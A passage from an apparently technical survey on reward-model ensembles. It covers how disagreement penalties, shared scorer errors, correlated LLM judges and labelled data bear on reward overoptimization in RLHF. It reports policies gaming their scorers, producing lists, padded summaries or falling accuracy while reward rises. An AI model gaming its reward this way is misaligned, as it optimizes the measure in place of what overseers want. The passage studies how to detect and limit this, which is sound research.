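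The misfit theorems treat disagreement as improvement, while this penalty treats it as a reason for distrust, because the theorems assume more about the scorers. If two scorers differ by 5 points on an output, at least one of them must be wrong by 2.5 or more. Convexity and realizability imply that the student is closer to the target on average. Without those assumptions, a developer has no reason to trust one scorer over the other. For the same reason, the bound in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* adds the misfit instead of subtracting it.

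Coste and colleagues tested the variance penalty with a setup based on Gao, Schulman and Hilton's, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Each ensemble had five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The team also flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the gold score never fell with either the variance penalty or the lowest-score rule, but it did fall with the plain mean when the labels were noisy.

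In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). Eliminating it with a single reward model required a KL weight of 0.2, which greatly reduced performance. So in this setup, disagreement provided information that the KL penalty alone did not.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found direct evidence that disagreement grows as a policy exploits a scorer. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, starting from five separate pretraining runs. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out preferences, but as reinforcement learning proceeded on a summarization task, they agreed less and less about how to rank the policy's outputs. Agreement fell more among models from different pretraining runs than among models that shared one.

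More varied ensembles also worked better. In best-of-n sampling on the same task, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than one from the starting policy in 85.3% of cases with a single scorer, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from several runs. Each reward model's scores for a prompt can be shifted by an arbitrary constant, which would create meaningless disagreement, so Eisenstein and colleagues trained the two scores in each pair to sum to roughly zero.

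### Errors that every scorer shares

A disagreement penalty can't detect an error that all the scorers make. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each scorer's error into a shared part and a part of its own. With J scorers whose own errors are independent and equally variable,

error variance of the mean score = shared variance + own variance / J

average disagreement = own variance × (J − 1)/J

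If five scorers have a shared variance of 1 and an own variance of 0.1, their average disagreement is only 0.08, but their mean score has an error variance of 1.02. Five scorers with a shared variance of 0 and an own variance of 1 disagree ten times as much, yet their mean score is more accurate, with an error variance of only 0.2.

No analysis of the scores can reveal the shared part of the errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* and Afrin and Shihab both point out that adding any function to the target and subtracting it from every scorer's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Adding scorers doesn't help either, since a larger J only reduces the contribution of their own errors.

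Eisenstein and colleagues found such errors in practice. On a helpfulness task, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, but after training against an ensemble the share rose to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers. The individual scorers in each ensemble encouraged the same changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved to outputs so unlike the training data that all the scorers extrapolated in the same wrong way.

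Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for the helpfulness task and found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Coste and colleagues' more favourable results may therefore depend on their use of a gold model to supply the preferences.

Models from different companies can still make correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority answer of 100 people as the reference. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so by a standard formula the nine judges carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the 1,000 items. On the 319 items where they all gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9% of the time. Two thirds of the items had medium or high disagreement among people,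 which probably raised these figures, but optimization would also tend to push a policy toward cases where judges fail.

An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows this happening during training. A small Qwen model learned to solve school maths problems, with a reward that averaged its own judgments with those of three frozen models from other families. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the average reward kept rising. The reward had no disagreement penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have helped.

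Afrin and Shihab compared several ways of combining five scorers, including a disagreement penalty, in best-of-32 sampling on maths problems. Using five scorers instead of one slightly improved the selected answers, but no other way of combining them clearly beat taking the mean. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the test could have missed a modest advantage.

A developer can instead penalize outputs that are unlike the scorer's training data. In *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues measure how unfamiliar a response is from one reward model's final-layer representation of it, which avoids keeping several models in memory. The measure can flag an unfamiliar response even when every scorer would agree on it. But it assumes that the representation is sound and only the final scoring layer is unreliable,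 so it could miss a bad response whose representation resembles those of good ones.

### Paying for correct labels

The gain has one unknown term, E[g(w − s)], which can't be determined from the scores alone. *Accuracy Is Not Value* uses correct labels to estimate it, multiplying each label in a random sample by w − s and averaging the products. Random errors in the labels don't bias the estimate if they average to zero on every input.

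In the coin-flip example, w − s = v, and the target is either ½u + v or −½u − v. Multiplying by v always gives a positive number for the first target and a negative number for the second. One correct label is therefore enough to tell whether the student improved, which no amount of unlabelled data could show.

The number of labels needed usually depends on how close the gain is to zero. Suppose the product of the label and w − s is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1. By the paper's bound, about 120 labels are enough to be 95% confident about the sign of a gain of 0.5, while a gain of 0.1 takes about 3,000. With a hundred weak models instead of one, a gain of 0.5 takes about 270 labels. Those 270 are enough for every weighted average of the hundred models, including one that the developer chooses after seeing the labels.

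Choosing the best weights is a separate problem. The expected excess error after n labels is at most (m − 1)/n, given m weak models, no prior knowledge of the target, and labels whose average square is at most 1 on every input. With five weak models and 400 labels, it would be at most 0.01, regardless of the student's size.

These results assume that the labelled inputs are sampled at random from the fixed distribution on which the developer wants to know the gain. Labels on reference outputs can therefore miss whatever a policy later exploits. In the three-output example, a developer would have to label about 3,000 reference outputs for a 95% chance of including C. Six would be enough if they came from the policy trained on the weak scores at λ = 3, which often produces C. The results also apply to that policy's outputs, as long as the policy stays fixed while the developer collects the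 labels. Further training changes the distribution, so the developer would then need new labels.

Kim and colleagues show that choosing which responses to compare can replace some of this repeated sampling. For policies that are linear in a known set of features, they select pairs of responses in advance so that the comparisons cover every direction of the feature space. Two rounds of training are then enough, no matter how rarely the reference policy gives good responses.

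Labels on a policy's outputs also measure its true value directly, and a good student can reduce the number of labels needed. The developer can average the student's scores over many unlabelled outputs and use the labelled ones only to estimate the student's average error, g − s. The number of labels needed is proportional to the variance of that error. For the policy at λ = 3, estimating the true value to within a standard error of 0.1 takes about 220 labels without a scorer and 610 when correcting the weak scorer's average. With the student that nearly knows the target, the variance is below 0.001 and a few labels would be enough. Prediction gain on the policy's outputs is therefore useful for estimating the policy's value, even though it doesn't improve the policy.

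The labels have to be correct. Afrin and Shihab show that if a developer uses a stronger model's scores instead, that model's random errors look exactly like an error shared by all the scorers. Two independent sources of labels can remove this effect, but the two learned models they tried had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

They also tried to use labelled data to bound how much best-of-n sampling could exploit the scorers' errors. With 80 pairs of maths answers, the estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, so the bound was no better than assuming the largest possible error. They calculate that a useful bound would require about 100,000 pairs.
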